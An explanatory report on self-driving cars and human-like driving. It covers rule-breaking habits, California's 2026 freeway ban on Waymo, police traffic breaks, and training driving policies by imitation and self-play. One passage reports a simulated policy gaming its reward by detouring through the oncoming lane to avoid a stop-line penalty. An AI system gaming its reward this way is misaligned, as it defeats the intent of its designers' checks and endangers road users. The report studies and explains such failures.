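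### Four questions to ask of a habit

A stricter approach is to ask four questions about any illegal habit before copying it. Do two rules conflict, so that the car must break one? Who bears the risk if the software is wrong? Do the people affected expect the behaviour? Would a court excuse a careful driver who did the same? The table gives answers for four common habits. The answers in the last column are estimates based on how the law generally treats drivers, and a court might be less lenient towards a company's written policy than towards one person's decision on the spot.

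| Habit | Do two rules conflict? | Who bears the risk? | Do they expect it? | Would a court excuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling through an empty all-way stop | No | Anyone the software has missed | A driver behind may; a hidden cyclist may not | Unlikely |
| Crossing a double line to pass a stopped lorry | Yes, if the lorry is staying there | Oncoming drivers, and people on foot near the lorry | Mostly | Probably, if the road was clear |
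| Speeding with the traffic | Rarely | Mainly people outside the car | Drivers do; pedestrians may misjudge it | Unlikely |
| Moving off before a pedestrian has left the crossing | No | The pedestrian | From a person, often; from a Waymo in 2025, not always | Perhaps, once she is well clear |

Only the stopped lorry does well on all four, and even there the answer depends on what the car can see. If the car needs 30 metres of the oncoming lane to get round the lorry and travels at 15 km/h, it is on the wrong side for about seven seconds, during which an oncoming car at 48 km/h covers 96 metres. The car should therefore have a clear view of at least 125 metres before it pulls out, but road authorities tend to paint double lines where drivers can't see that far. The software also has to establish that the lorry is unloading and not waiting at a red light. British law avoids the conflict by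 letting drivers cross a solid centre line to pass a stationary vehicle when the way is clear. Legislators elsewhere could write the same exception, so that the car would not have to break a rule.

The cyclist in the video is a weaker case than the lorry because the car can keep moving behind her. If it would otherwise do 40 km/h, following her at 20 km/h for a kilometre adds 90 seconds to the trip. Local law also matters. One of the experts pointed out that in Britain a driver may cross the line to overtake a cyclist riding below 10 mph.

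Speeding has more serious support than the table suggests. An American safety consultant among the 18 experts argued that a car should match the speed of traffic, even above the limit, when keeping to the limit would increase the risk. The same consultant wanted cars to obey the law at roundabouts where local drivers routinely ignore it. On a motorway where everyone is going slightly too fast, a single slow car forces others to change lanes, but it can usually keep to the slow lane, and no rule obliges it to exceed the limit. In a city, speeding puts people at risk who gain nothing from it. The car in the crosswalk game needed about 18 metres to stop from 48 km/h. If it had started at 56 km/h, it would still be doing 33 km/h at the end of that distance and would hit a pedestrian standing there.

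Drivers creep at crossings in two ways. Some edge forward before the pedestrian has passed, which presses her to hurry and repeats the false starts that made people hesitate in front of the Stanford car with the hidden driver. Others move off after she has passed, which is milder. On a narrow street this saves almost no time. If the car is 1.9 metres wide and in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, she is out of the lane 0.7 seconds after passing the bonnet. If she still has two more lanes to cross, waiting for her to reach the kerb takes another six seconds, and few drivers would wait that long. In that case a self-driving car could reasonably set off slowly once she is a couple of metres clear and still walking away. Schreiber complained that the car accelerated as soon as he was past.

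Before a company lets its cars break one rule to follow another, it has to check that the second rule applies. Waymo's software found a conflict between staying stopped for a school bus and not impeding it, but the law requires drivers to wait while the bus's stop arm is out, which is also what the bus driver wants.

### Who answers for the violation

With a supervised system, the person behind the wheel is still the driver and gets the ticket. A Tesla owner who chose "Assertive" could have paid a fine for a manoeuvre that Tesla designed. When there is no driver, who gets the ticket depends on the state. Police in Austin and Atlanta cited Waymo itself for the school-bus violations, according to Education Week (2026).

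California's police could not do that in 2025. The two San Bruno officers were looking for impaired drivers, and talking about how human the Waymos had become, when one made its illegal U-turn opposite them. They put their lights on and the car pulled over, but they had nobody to cite. A Waymo operator apologised through a speaker and promised to look into it.

Since 1 July 2026, California police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic rule have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer, under the section reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*. The notice gives the alleged violation, the time and place, and the number plate. The manufacturer may contest the notice, which does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe.

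The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that the officer can tell the remote operator a notice is coming and leave it in the car with the registration papers. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to send it to the department, or 24 if the officer has marked the driving as dangerous. A manufacturer that fails to do so can lose its permit.

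The section sets no fine for the violation itself, but a fine the size of an ordinary traffic ticket would hardly matter to a large fleet. If one in every 1,000 of Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides earned a $200 ticket, the fines would cost 20 cents a ride, and the company might well decide that the time saved was worth it. The department has a stronger sanction in the permit, through which it can restrict where a whole fleet may drive. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reported that the department banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026 as an "imminent hazard".

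## Police signals and road closures: California's freeway ban on Waymo

The freeway ban followed two incidents. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymos drove into a closed work area on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. A video of the attempt spread widely on social media.

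Waymo had counted eight closed-lane incidents since 1 October, and three more followed on 9 November. On 11 November the Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on any Californian freeway. The Associated Press reported that the department considered the cars' repeated entry into construction zones where people were working an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department's spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, said the incident with the highway patrol had also contributed to the order.

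The ban became public on 17 November. The same day, Waymo said that it had also temporarily stopped freeway driving in its other markets, that the Highway 101 incidents had involved no injuries or collisions, and that it was working with the state to resume. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that Waymo's cars had until then used freeways in five of the company's 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

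On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Each covered 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet.

At the end of November Waymo was still working on its software for closed lanes, and in the meantime it kept its cars off freeways but let them drive on ordinary streets. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, California will lift the ban when Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem by showing that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. Until then, the company plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

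### What a traffic break is

The patrol cars on Interstate 280 were making a traffic break, which lets officers empty a stretch of freeway without closing it. One or more patrol cars join the road, switch on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. The traffic ahead drives on, leaving a gap where a crew can remove debris or clear a crash. Sometimes officers use a break only to slow drivers down before they reach a crash hidden by a bend. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes seeing one officer control six lanes with a single car.

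Suppose there is debris five kilometres ahead, traffic normally moves at 105 km/h, and the patrol car holds everyone behind it to 50 km/h. The last car in front of the patrol car passes the debris after 2.9 minutes, and the patrol car arrives after 6 minutes, so a crew clearing the debris has about three minutes on an empty road. If a car slips past the patrol car halfway and returns to 105 km/h, it reaches the debris after 4.4 minutes, when the crew may have been standing in the lane for a minute and a half.

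Hogan doubts the Waymo would have done much harm, because these cars are good at avoiding collisions. That may be right on a straight road in clear weather. But a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 85 metres to stop from 105 km/h, and officers often make traffic breaks because drivers can't see far enough ahead. The crew also has little reason to look out for a car the patrol should have held back. A traffic break is safe only if the officers can predict that everyone will stay behind them.

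### Why drivers who have never seen one stay behind

Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California and was "plenty confused" by the first one, but slowed down and stayed behind the police. The patrol car was swerving with its lights on, which evidently meant that drivers should not pass it.

That inference can be written as a calculation, with invented numbers. A driver sees a patrol car ahead with its lights on. Before she notices how it is moving, she thinks there is a 5% chance that the officer wants to hold back everybody behind. It is much more likely that the officer is on the way to an emergency or is after one particular driver. But an officer on the way to an emergency drives fast, and one who is after a particular driver follows that driver's car. Suppose officers who want to hold traffic back weave slowly across all the lanes nine times in ten, and other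 officers do so once in 200. Once she sees the weaving, the probability that she is meant to stay behind is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.005) ≈ 0.90

A driver needs only a rough idea of what police officers do and why, even if she has never seen the manoeuvre or heard its name.

She would have good reason to stay back even if she were much less sure. If she is wrong to wait, she loses a few minutes, while if she is wrong to pass, she may hit somebody. The drivers around her are also slowing down, which is further evidence. (Following the other drivers is not always safe: at the school bus in Austin, four of them had already driven past illegally.)

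Hogan thinks any other driver would have stayed behind the patrol cars. That is one motorist's experience, and some drivers would probably pass if they could, which is presumably one reason the patrol cars weave across every lane. Still, the method would hardly work if many drivers tried to pass.

### Which step failed

A driver who meets a closure or a police officer has to notice the cones, lights or raised hand and know the rule that applies. If the rule doesn't settle what to do, the driver also has to work out what the officer or road crew wants. Waymo's incidents in 2026 seem to involve failures at different steps.

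| Incident | What the cars did | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones, six times in all | Detection |
| San Francisco Bay Area, 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes | Detection, or ranking the closure below another hazard |
| Highway 101, 5 November | Three cars entered a closed work area | Unclear, perhaps the same as in May |
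| Interstate 280, 6 November | Tried to pass patrol cars making a traffic break | Probably inference |
| Junction directed by hand, before the November recall | Stopped for an officer, then did not stay stopped | Treating the signal as over when it still applied |

The April and May entries have the best evidence because they come from Waymo's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix the cars "did not recognize" the signs. In the Bay Area the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The report does not specify those hazards, but one might be a car ahead braking hard beside a row of cones, which the software could avoid by steering through a gap between them. A human driver might do the same, and would be right to if the only alternative was a crash. The software's mistake was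 to drive into a place where people were working when the other danger did not justify it.

As with the school buses, the software gave too much weight to a reason for moving. It may have made a similar mistake on Interstate 280. A planner that has learned to go round a stopped delivery lorry may treat a slow vehicle with free space beside it as another obstruction. But the video can't show whether the software missed the flashing lights, detected them and misjudged what they meant, or gave priority to something else.

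Waymo had already tried once to fix the construction-zone problem. It took its cars off freeways after the May incidents, decided on a recall on 8 June, and began sending out new software on 16 June. The update improved how cars recognised construction zones, ranked those zones higher among hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down helps even when the software is unsure, because at 50 km/h the car needs only about 23 metres to stop, not 85. Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by October they were entering closed lanes again. Groveman stressed that the November incidents came after these fixes, so the department had reason to doubt that another software update would be enough by itself.

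The June update also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. Officers make a traffic break well before the place they are protecting, so a driver behind them may not see any cones. The improvement therefore may not have helped the car on Interstate 280.

### An officer out of sight

The recall over hand signals is the clearest case of a car that detected and obeyed a signal but still misjudged the situation. A Waymo followed an officer's directions at a junction, then briefly lost sight of the officer when something blocked its view, and a collision followed. 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车* (2026), which relays NHTSA's recall notice, describes the fault as one where a car stops for an officer's signal but might not stay stopped. The fault affected software that predated a 17 September update. Waymo finished updating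 the fleet on 6 November, the day of the traffic break.

A 12-metre bus moving at 15 km/h takes 2.9 seconds to pass a given point. If a self-driving car treats a police officer's instruction to wait as over once the bus hides the officer, and pulls away at 1.5 m/s², it will have moved six metres by the time the bus has gone. A human driver would assume that the officer was still there and still wanted the cars to wait.

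Engineers can turn most of this into a rule that a car signalled to stop must stay stopped until an officer signals it to go. The rule works for the bus, but it fails if the officer gets into a patrol car and drives away without signalling. The car should then follow the traffic lights again. If it keeps waiting, it adds to the trouble self-driving cars already cause by stopping for no visible reason. To know that the signal to stop no longer applies, the driver has to understand why the officer was there.

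Hogan raises two harder cases. Someone other than a police officer may wave a car through a red light, perhaps to get traffic moving after a crash, or as a prank. An officer may also divert traffic onto a freeway that the robotaxi is not allowed to use. Since 11 November, the second case could happen anywhere in California, and a Waymo in that position would have to disobey either the officer or the department.

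A person could decide for the car in such cases, and the June changes allowed remote staff to help more when a car enters a freeway construction zone. Remote help suits a junction better than a freeway because a car at a junction can wait for the answer, while a car on a freeway at 105 km/h travels about 290 metres in ten seconds. Remote staff can also make mistakes, as one did in failing to identify the school bus in Austin.

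### What a car can look up

The traffic break supports one part of the case for human-like driving, because the police and the road crew rely on drivers to respond in a certain way, and even a driver who has never met the situation can work out how. Drivers can do this without the traffic break having to be on a list of road customs. Hogan uses such cases to argue that driving is a social behaviour as well as a matter of rules, and expects companies to deal with unusual cases "recall by recall".

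Little of what went wrong involved an unwritten norm. California law requires drivers to obey a police officer's traffic directions and generally prohibits overtaking on the shoulder. Cones and ramp-closure signs mark closures explicitly, so drivers don't have to infer them. Making Waymo's cars brake, creep or show courtesy more like human drivers would not have kept them out of the work zones. The cars needed the human ability to recognize what other people are trying to do, and ordinary drivers still seem better at this than the software, whatever the fleets' overall crash records.

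Some of the remedies don't resemble human driving. Road authorities plan many closures in advance, so a company can add them to its map before any car sets out, and Waymo's June changes included better identification of planned construction zones. A car that finds an unexpected closure can warn the rest of the fleet within seconds, which human drivers can't do nearly as well. Such warnings would have been particularly useful to Waymo, whose failures came in groups: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May, three on 5 November and three on 9 November. Cars with the same software are likely to misread the same cones in the same way, so without a warning each one that arrives may repeat the mistake.

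The highway patrol could likewise send robotaxi companies an electronic message whenever it starts a traffic break. But an officer who has just seen a mattress in the fast lane may not have time to send one, so the cars would also need a rule. They could be programmed never to overtake a moving patrol car with its lights on unless an officer waves them past, which would cover nearly every traffic break. The rule would occasionally delay passengers by a few minutes, but the software would not have to identify the officer's purpose.

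Engineers can easily write that rule now that they have seen the video. Before 6 November they would have had to anticipate the situation, along with every other arrangement that police, road crews and bystanders might improvise. A driver who can infer what the officer wants doesn't need to anticipate them all. If a company's software can't make that inference, the company has to make its cars cautious enough when something unfamiliar is happening ahead that the first encounter does no harm. On a freeway that means slowing down and staying behind whoever seems to be in charge, since stopping dead in a fast lane would create a new danger.

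## Training a driving policy to behave like people

An engineer can write a rule about patrol cars, but most humanlike driving is hard to put into rules. For example, how soon a driver eases off for someone who is indicating depends on the speeds, the gaps, the weather and the queue behind. Researchers therefore train the driving policy, the part of the software that chooses the car's next movement from what it perceives. They can train it on recordings of human drivers, by trial and error in a simulator, or with both methods.

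### Copying recorded drivers

Imitation learning trains a driving policy to predict what a human driver would do. In its simplest form, each training example pairs a car's surroundings at one moment with the driver's next action. Training adjusts the policy to give the recorded actions the highest possible probability, which is the same as minimizing their surprise, −log P(x). The policy learns unwritten habits, such as how much room drivers leave when passing a parked van.

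Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained a policy to imitate human drivers using 30 minutes of driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of nine-second traffic scenes. It matched 97–99% of the recorded actions. But when it controlled every car in 10,000 new scenes, only 49% of the cars reached their destinations, while 14% collided and 15% left the road.

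Even with 98% accuracy, a policy that makes ten decisions a second would complete an eight-second trip without an error only 20% of the time if its errors were independent. Most of the errors are tiny, but a car 1.9 metres wide has only 0.8 metres to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane, and at 50 km/h a heading error of one degree uses that up in 3.3 seconds. Human drivers correct the heading long before then, so the recordings contain few examples of a car about to leave its lane. The policy therefore has little to copy when it reaches that position, and each error makes the next one more likely.

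Cornelisse and Vinitsky also replayed the recorded cars' steering and acceleration without a learned policy. They estimated these controls from the cars' positions and rounded them to the nearest of 651 combinations. Only 78% of the cars reached their destinations, because small errors accumulated and nothing corrected them. Some of the imitation policy's failures therefore probably come from the simulator's coarse controls.

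Imitation models cause fewer collisions when trained on more data. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested a stronger imitation model among recorded human drivers. It caused a collision in 12.5% of scenes when trained on 30 minutes of data, and in 1.6% when trained on the full 52 days.

Even 52 days of driving are unlikely to include a police-reported crash. At an average of 40 km/h, they cover about 50,000 km. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites a rate of one such crash per 829,000 km for American drivers, which gives the whole dataset about a 6% chance of including one. A policy that only copies this driving therefore has almost no examples of the last second before a collision.

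### Practising against copies

Reinforcement learning needs no recordings of good driving. The policy tries actions in a simulator, a reward function scores the results, and training makes the higher-scoring actions more likely. In self-play, copies of the same policy drive all the cars, so the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy does. A computer can generate years of this driving in an hour, including plenty of near misses.

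A driving policy trained among copies of itself may not drive well among people. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road and each can swerve to its own left or right. They pass safely if both go left or both go right. A reward for arriving undamaged is the same either way, so training may settle on left. The copies will then pass each other safely but collide with human drivers who swerve right.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a policy trained on a simulated map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers hope to use it on real roads. The policy was rewarded for making progress and staying in its lane, and penalised for collisions and red-light violations, but not for failing to yield at a give-way line. In 63 tests, one car approached a junction on the main road while another approached on a side road with a give-way line. The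 cars never collided, but in 59% of the tests the car on the main road, which had priority, gave way. When the researchers hid the give-way lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one test.

This convention works when all the cars are copies of the same policy. If a self-driving car on the main road yields to a human driver on the side road, who stops at the line as the law requires, both might end up waiting. A self-driving car on the side road might pull out in front of a human driver on the main road who does not intend to slow down.

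The policy was no better with pedestrians. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it usually steered behind them, but in 15% of tests it drove across in front. At traffic lights, the simulator penalised cars for crossing a line painted over the lane that entered the junction, so some avoided the penalty by going round the line in the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues used small neural networks, so more training or a larger model might remove some of these faults. They also suggest improving the rewards and adding human driving data.

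### Self-play with a human reference

Cornelisse and Vinitsky combined the two methods. They first trained the imitation policy on 30 minutes of driving and froze it, then trained a second policy by self-play with a penalty for departing from the first. The second policy maximises the expected value of

Σ [ γᵗ · r(oₜ, aₜ) − λ · D(τ‖π) ]

where the sum runs over the time steps t of a trip. At each step the car observes oₜ and takes action aₜ, a combination of steering and acceleration. The reward r is 1 when the car gets within two metres of its destination and 0 at every other step. There is no explicit penalty for a crash, but the simulator removes any car that crashes or leaves the road, so it can't earn the reward. The discount γ is 0.99, so each tenth of a second of delay reduces the reward by 1%.

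The remaining term compares the frozen imitation policy τ with the policy in training, π:

D(τ‖π) = Σ τ(a) · log( τ(a) / π(a) )

The sum runs over all the actions a the car could take. The result, D, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It can be read as how much more surprised, on average, an observer watching a driver who follows τ would be if they had expected π rather than τ. It is zero when the two policies are identical.

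The weight λ sets how much human-likeness counts relative to reward. Suppose a car can cut in ahead of another or wait one second. Among copies of the same policy, cutting in is safe because the other car brakes. Cutting in earns a reward of 1, while waiting earns about 0.9 because later rewards are discounted. Recorded drivers cut in 10% of the time. The table shows how often the best policy cuts in at different values of λ.

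| Weight λ | Chance of cutting in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 91% |
| 0.06 | 52% |
| 1 | 11% |
| Very large | 10% |

A weight of zero gives plain self-play, in which the car cuts in every time to save a second, while a very large weight brings training back to imitation, and the policy reproduces the faults of its 30-minute reference. In the actual training, Cornelisse and Vinitsky also multiplied the reward term by 1 − λ, so the weight λ could range from 0 to 1. They tried values from 0.001 to 0.2, and 0.06 worked best overall.

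At that weight, 93% of cars reached their destinations, 3.5% left the road and 3.0% collided. The paper's headline figures come from the 200 scenes used in training, with copies of the policy driving every car. A harder test uses new scenes in which the policy drives one car and the others repeat what the recorded drivers did.

| Policy, in new scenes | Collisions among copies | Collisions among recorded drivers | Destinations reached among recorded drivers |
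|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |
| Plain self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Self-play with the human penalty | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |

The policy trained by plain self-play collided three times as often when the other cars were not copies of itself. Adding the human penalty nearly halved those collisions, which supports the idea that many of them came from conventions that people don't share. The penalised policy still collided at least as often as the imitation policy, although far more of its cars reached their destinations. In the training scenes, the penalty helped most where paths crossed. There, the plain self-play policy collided in 40–65% of cases, while the penalised policy did only slightly worse than it did among copies of itself.

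The penalty also made the driving look more human. The penalised policy scored 0.54 on a measure of how far a car strays from the recorded driver's path to the same destination, compared with 1.32 for plain self-play and 0.31 for imitation.

The penalised policy's small safety advantage when driving among copies of itself may be luck. When Cornelisse and Vinitsky repeated the training ten times on 50 scenes, plain self-play averaged 3.3% collisions and the penalised version 5.0%. The case for the penalty therefore depends on the tests with recorded drivers. Those tests are seriously limited because recorded drivers can't respond to the policy's car by braking, swerving or accepting an offer of right of way, so they will drive into a car that a real person would have avoided.

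The reference may also not be entirely human. Cornelisse and Vinitsky used only the paths of the cars that recorded the scenes, because their positions were the most accurate. Those cars belonged to a self-driving fleet, so software may have done some of the driving.

### Variety instead of human data

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained their policy without human driving data. It drove 1.6 billion km in simulation, the equivalent of 9,500 years, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

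The simulated drivers were copies of one policy, but differences between them kept them from relying on each other. Each had its own random weights for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, staying in lane, driving smoothly and obeying lights and stop signs. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. No driver could observe another's weights. Up to 5% of the cars occasionally failed to detect other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply at random moments. A policy that relies on everyone following one convention does badly in such traffic, so training favours defensive driving.

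The policy beat the best specialised systems on three established benchmarks. In one, built from 44,097 recorded scenes, it had 187 collisions, of which the researchers judged only five to be both its fault and avoidable. The paper describes these tests as driving among humans, but a simple car-following formula controlled the other vehicles' speed. The results therefore show that the policy can handle vehicles it never trained with, but don't yet show that it can handle human drivers.

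Human norms also entered the training through the reward, which contained the rules on lanes, red lights and stop signs. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine separately tuned reward terms. The engineers limited red lights to ten seconds in training, because a policy that discounts later rewards might otherwise learn to run the long ones. The policy had to learn for itself how to merge, share a bottleneck and make room. It does all three reliably among copies of itself, but it is harder to tell whether it does them as people would.

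### Scoring resemblance

The usual test is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. A policy receives 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene and generates many possible versions of the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. The scorer measures how probable the real outcome was among those versions, based on road users' speed and acceleration, the distances and collisions between them, and whether they stayed on the road. It combines these results into one score, and a higher score means more realistic behavior.

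Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' policy scored 0.62, better than several systems trained on human driving but below the best. This is a respectable result for a policy that had never encountered human driving. However, two points of the score came from tiny random errors that the researchers added to the simulated positions to mimic sensor noise, rather than from how the policy drove.

The score rewards driving that matches the recording, whether good or bad. As Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out, a perfect result on collisions would require the simulated cars to crash whenever the recorded ones did. Crashes are rare, so everyday habits probably affect the score more. If recorded drivers follow one second behind the car in front, a policy that keeps two seconds loses points. So does one that stops fully where the recorded drivers roll through, or that judges oncoming speed better than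 the drivers at Jackson Hole.

Cornelisse and colleagues repeated the 2024 method on a much larger scale, with about 63 years of simulated driving, and compared realism with safety among recorded drivers.

| Policy | Human driving used | Realism score | Collisions it caused | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | None | 0.680 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with the human penalty | 30 minutes | 0.725 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
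| Imitation | 52 days | 0.755 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

The most realistic policy caused more than twice as many collisions as the one trained with 30 minutes of human driving. The human penalty made collisions both rarer and milder. The risk of serious injury rises substantially when a collision involves a change of speed above 15 mph. With the best version of each policy, this happened in 23% of the collisions caused by plain self-play and 2% of those caused by self-play with the penalty.

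But the cars with the penalty left the road more often. The self-play policy trained without human data reached its destination without a collision or leaving the road on 96.7% of trips, compared with 96.8% for the one trained with 30 minutes of human data. Thirty hours raised the figure to 97.6%. So 30 minutes of human data changed how the cars failed more than how often they failed. This is still an improvement for people outside the car, because a car that clips the kerb usually does them less harm than one that hits them.

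The human data also made the cars less hurried. Their trips took 6.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.8 under plain self-play, and they kept longer gaps and gave way more at junctions. Cornelisse and colleagues explain that a discounted reward gives a policy more reward the earlier it arrives, while people are content to arrive on time.

In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) used a large imitation model trained on the whole Waymo dataset as their reference. At each step they also rewarded the policy with the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to its action, which penalised actions that were unlikely for a human driver according to the model. The policy scored 0.741 for realism, against 0.710 for plain self-play, 0.716 for a version of Cornelisse and Vinitsky's method and 0.766 for the best imitation model. These figures can't be compared directly with those in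 the table, because the pedestrians and cyclists in this test followed their recorded paths.

Chang and colleagues also reversed the divergence, using D(π‖τ) where Cornelisse and Vinitsky had used D(τ‖π). This choice affects which human habits the policy keeps. Suppose people give way at a certain kind of junction four times in five, and engineers want a car that always does. With the reversed version, the penalty for always giving way is 0.32 bits. With the original, the penalty grows without limit as the car's chance of going first approaches zero, because the policy must keep some probability for everything the recorded drivers did. Engineers who want the human style without its worst habits therefore have a reason to prefer the reversed version.

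None of these tests covers more than nine seconds. The family at the kerb waited 11 seconds before the driverless car moved off, so a nine-second clip would have missed its false start. The tests also can't show whether people would prefer the resulting driving style.

### Courtesy as an angle

A policy trained on recordings may learn to let other cars in, but nobody can read off how courteous it is. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, made courtesy an explicit setting. They borrowed social value orientation from psychology, where it describes how people divide rewards between themselves and someone else, and expressed it as an angle φ:

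utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × the other's reward

At 0°, a driver cares only about their own reward. At 45°, they weigh their own reward and the other person's equally, and at 90° they care only about the other person's. A negative angle describes a competitive driver, who gains from the other's loss.

Suppose letting a car merge delays me by 2 seconds and saves its driver 5. My utility from yielding is −2 cos φ + 5 sin φ, which is positive when tan φ > 2/5, or when φ is above about 22°. I would therefore let the car in if my angle were 45°, but not if it were 10°. If yielding delayed me by 5 seconds and saved the other driver 2, I would need an angle above 68°.

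The two-person formula leaves out the drivers behind me. If I yield and three of them also lose 2 seconds each, the four of us lose 8 seconds to save one driver 5. When the formula includes their losses along with the merging driver's gain, no angle between 0° and 90° justifies yielding. A self-driving car that accounts only for the driver it can help may delay a whole queue as a courtesy to one person.

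The software estimates another driver's angle from how they drive. It predicts the path that each candidate angle would produce and favours the angle whose path best matches the driver's own. Schwarting and colleagues tested this on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101 in California. Their baseline treated other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. Compared with this baseline, modelling the drivers as selfish players who respond to each other reduced the squared error in predicted positions by 5%. Giving each driver the best fixed angle reduced it by 18%, and letting the angle change during the merge reduced it by 25%.

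The gain is useful because a car that can tell who is about to make room can merge without forcing its way in. It is less convincing as evidence that the angle measures character, because adding an adjustable number usually improves a prediction, and in the paper's main example the driver in the other lane went from selfish to cooperative and back within seconds. Wang and colleagues object that urgency heavily influences how people drive, so judging drivers' ethics from their movements is unfair. Their own measure counts violations of right of way, which avoids guessing at motives but can't identify a driver who is about to give up priority voluntarily.

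Schwarting and colleagues found that merging drivers were more competitive than other drivers, and suggested that a self-driving car could also become more competitive when merging. That would be human-like, but a company could use the same formula to make the car behave differently. At 45°, the car yields whenever yielding saves the other driver more time than the car loses, while at 10° the saving has to be almost six times the loss.

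### Limits on a learned policy

Training makes dangerous actions unlikely but can't rule them out, so engineers can add a separate layer that checks the policy's proposals. In the system PlusAI (2026) describes for its self-driving trucks, the learned policy proposes several paths, and the layer checks each one for collisions and violations of other basic constraints. The truck then takes the best path that passes. Schwarting and colleagues build safety limits into the calculation itself, so the car chooses the most courteous or assertive manoeuvre only from those that satisfy the limits.

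Suppose a self-driving truck has learned from human drivers to follow one second behind the car in front, which is 28 metres at 100 km/h. If the car can brake at 8 m/s² and the truck reacts in half a second but brakes at only 5 m/s², the truck needs 43 metres to be sure of stopping in time. The safety layer would reject any path that brought the truck closer than that, even though it learned the shorter gap from people. Other drivers would probably cut into the longer gap, and the truck would have to drop back each time.

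If engineers design the safety layer around the worst that other road users could do, it would reject every path in dense traffic and bring back the freezing robot problem. If they count on too much cooperation, it would allow the aggressive manoeuvres it was meant to stop. They have to decide how hard the car in front might brake and how far an oncoming driver will move over, and the second decision requires the same predictions of human behaviour that the policy uses.

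A collision check also misses violations that don't put the car on course to hit anyone. It could have approved the path a Waymo took around the school bus in Atlanta, provided no child was in the way at that moment. The layer therefore needs traffic rules as well as physics, including rules about stop arms, closed lanes and moving patrol cars. Thirty minutes of ordinary driving probably wouldn't include any of these situations.

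## Whether people trust a car more when it drives like a person

A driving policy can score well for realism even if nobody trusts the car. To study trust, researchers have to put people in or near the car and decide what to measure. Stated trust is whether people say they would rely on the car, while comfort is how the ride or encounter feels. Willingness to share the road is an attitude towards having such cars around. Reliance is behaviour, such as stepping off the kerb in the expectation that the car will stop.

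A passenger may find a robotaxi comfortable because it brakes gently but doubt that it would notice a cyclist at night. A pedestrian may want robotaxis banned but still step out in front of them. Even when the same people rate both safety and trust, the two ratings may depend on different things. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes an experiment on partly automated driving in which safety ratings seemed to fall when the car's acceleration changed abruptly, while trust ratings seemed to rise with how far its path deviated. The researchers warn that these exploratory results may hold only for their overtaking scenario.

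### Passengers and their own driving style

Engineers who wanted to personalise self-driving cars commonly assumed that aggressive drivers would want aggressive cars and cautious drivers cautious ones. Basu, Yang and colleagues tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator (*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, 2018). Each student first drove a 9.6-mile route with lane changes, junctions and a stretch of expressway. In a later session, the students rode as passengers while the simulated car repeated some of these manoeuvres in four styles: the student's own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that students would not recognise their own driving.

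The students tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, with longer gaps and slower turns, and to believe that this style was their own. On each task, 80–93% preferred the style they thought was closest to how they drove, but 46–67% were wrong about which style that was. One student, watching a replay of their own driving, felt that the car "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

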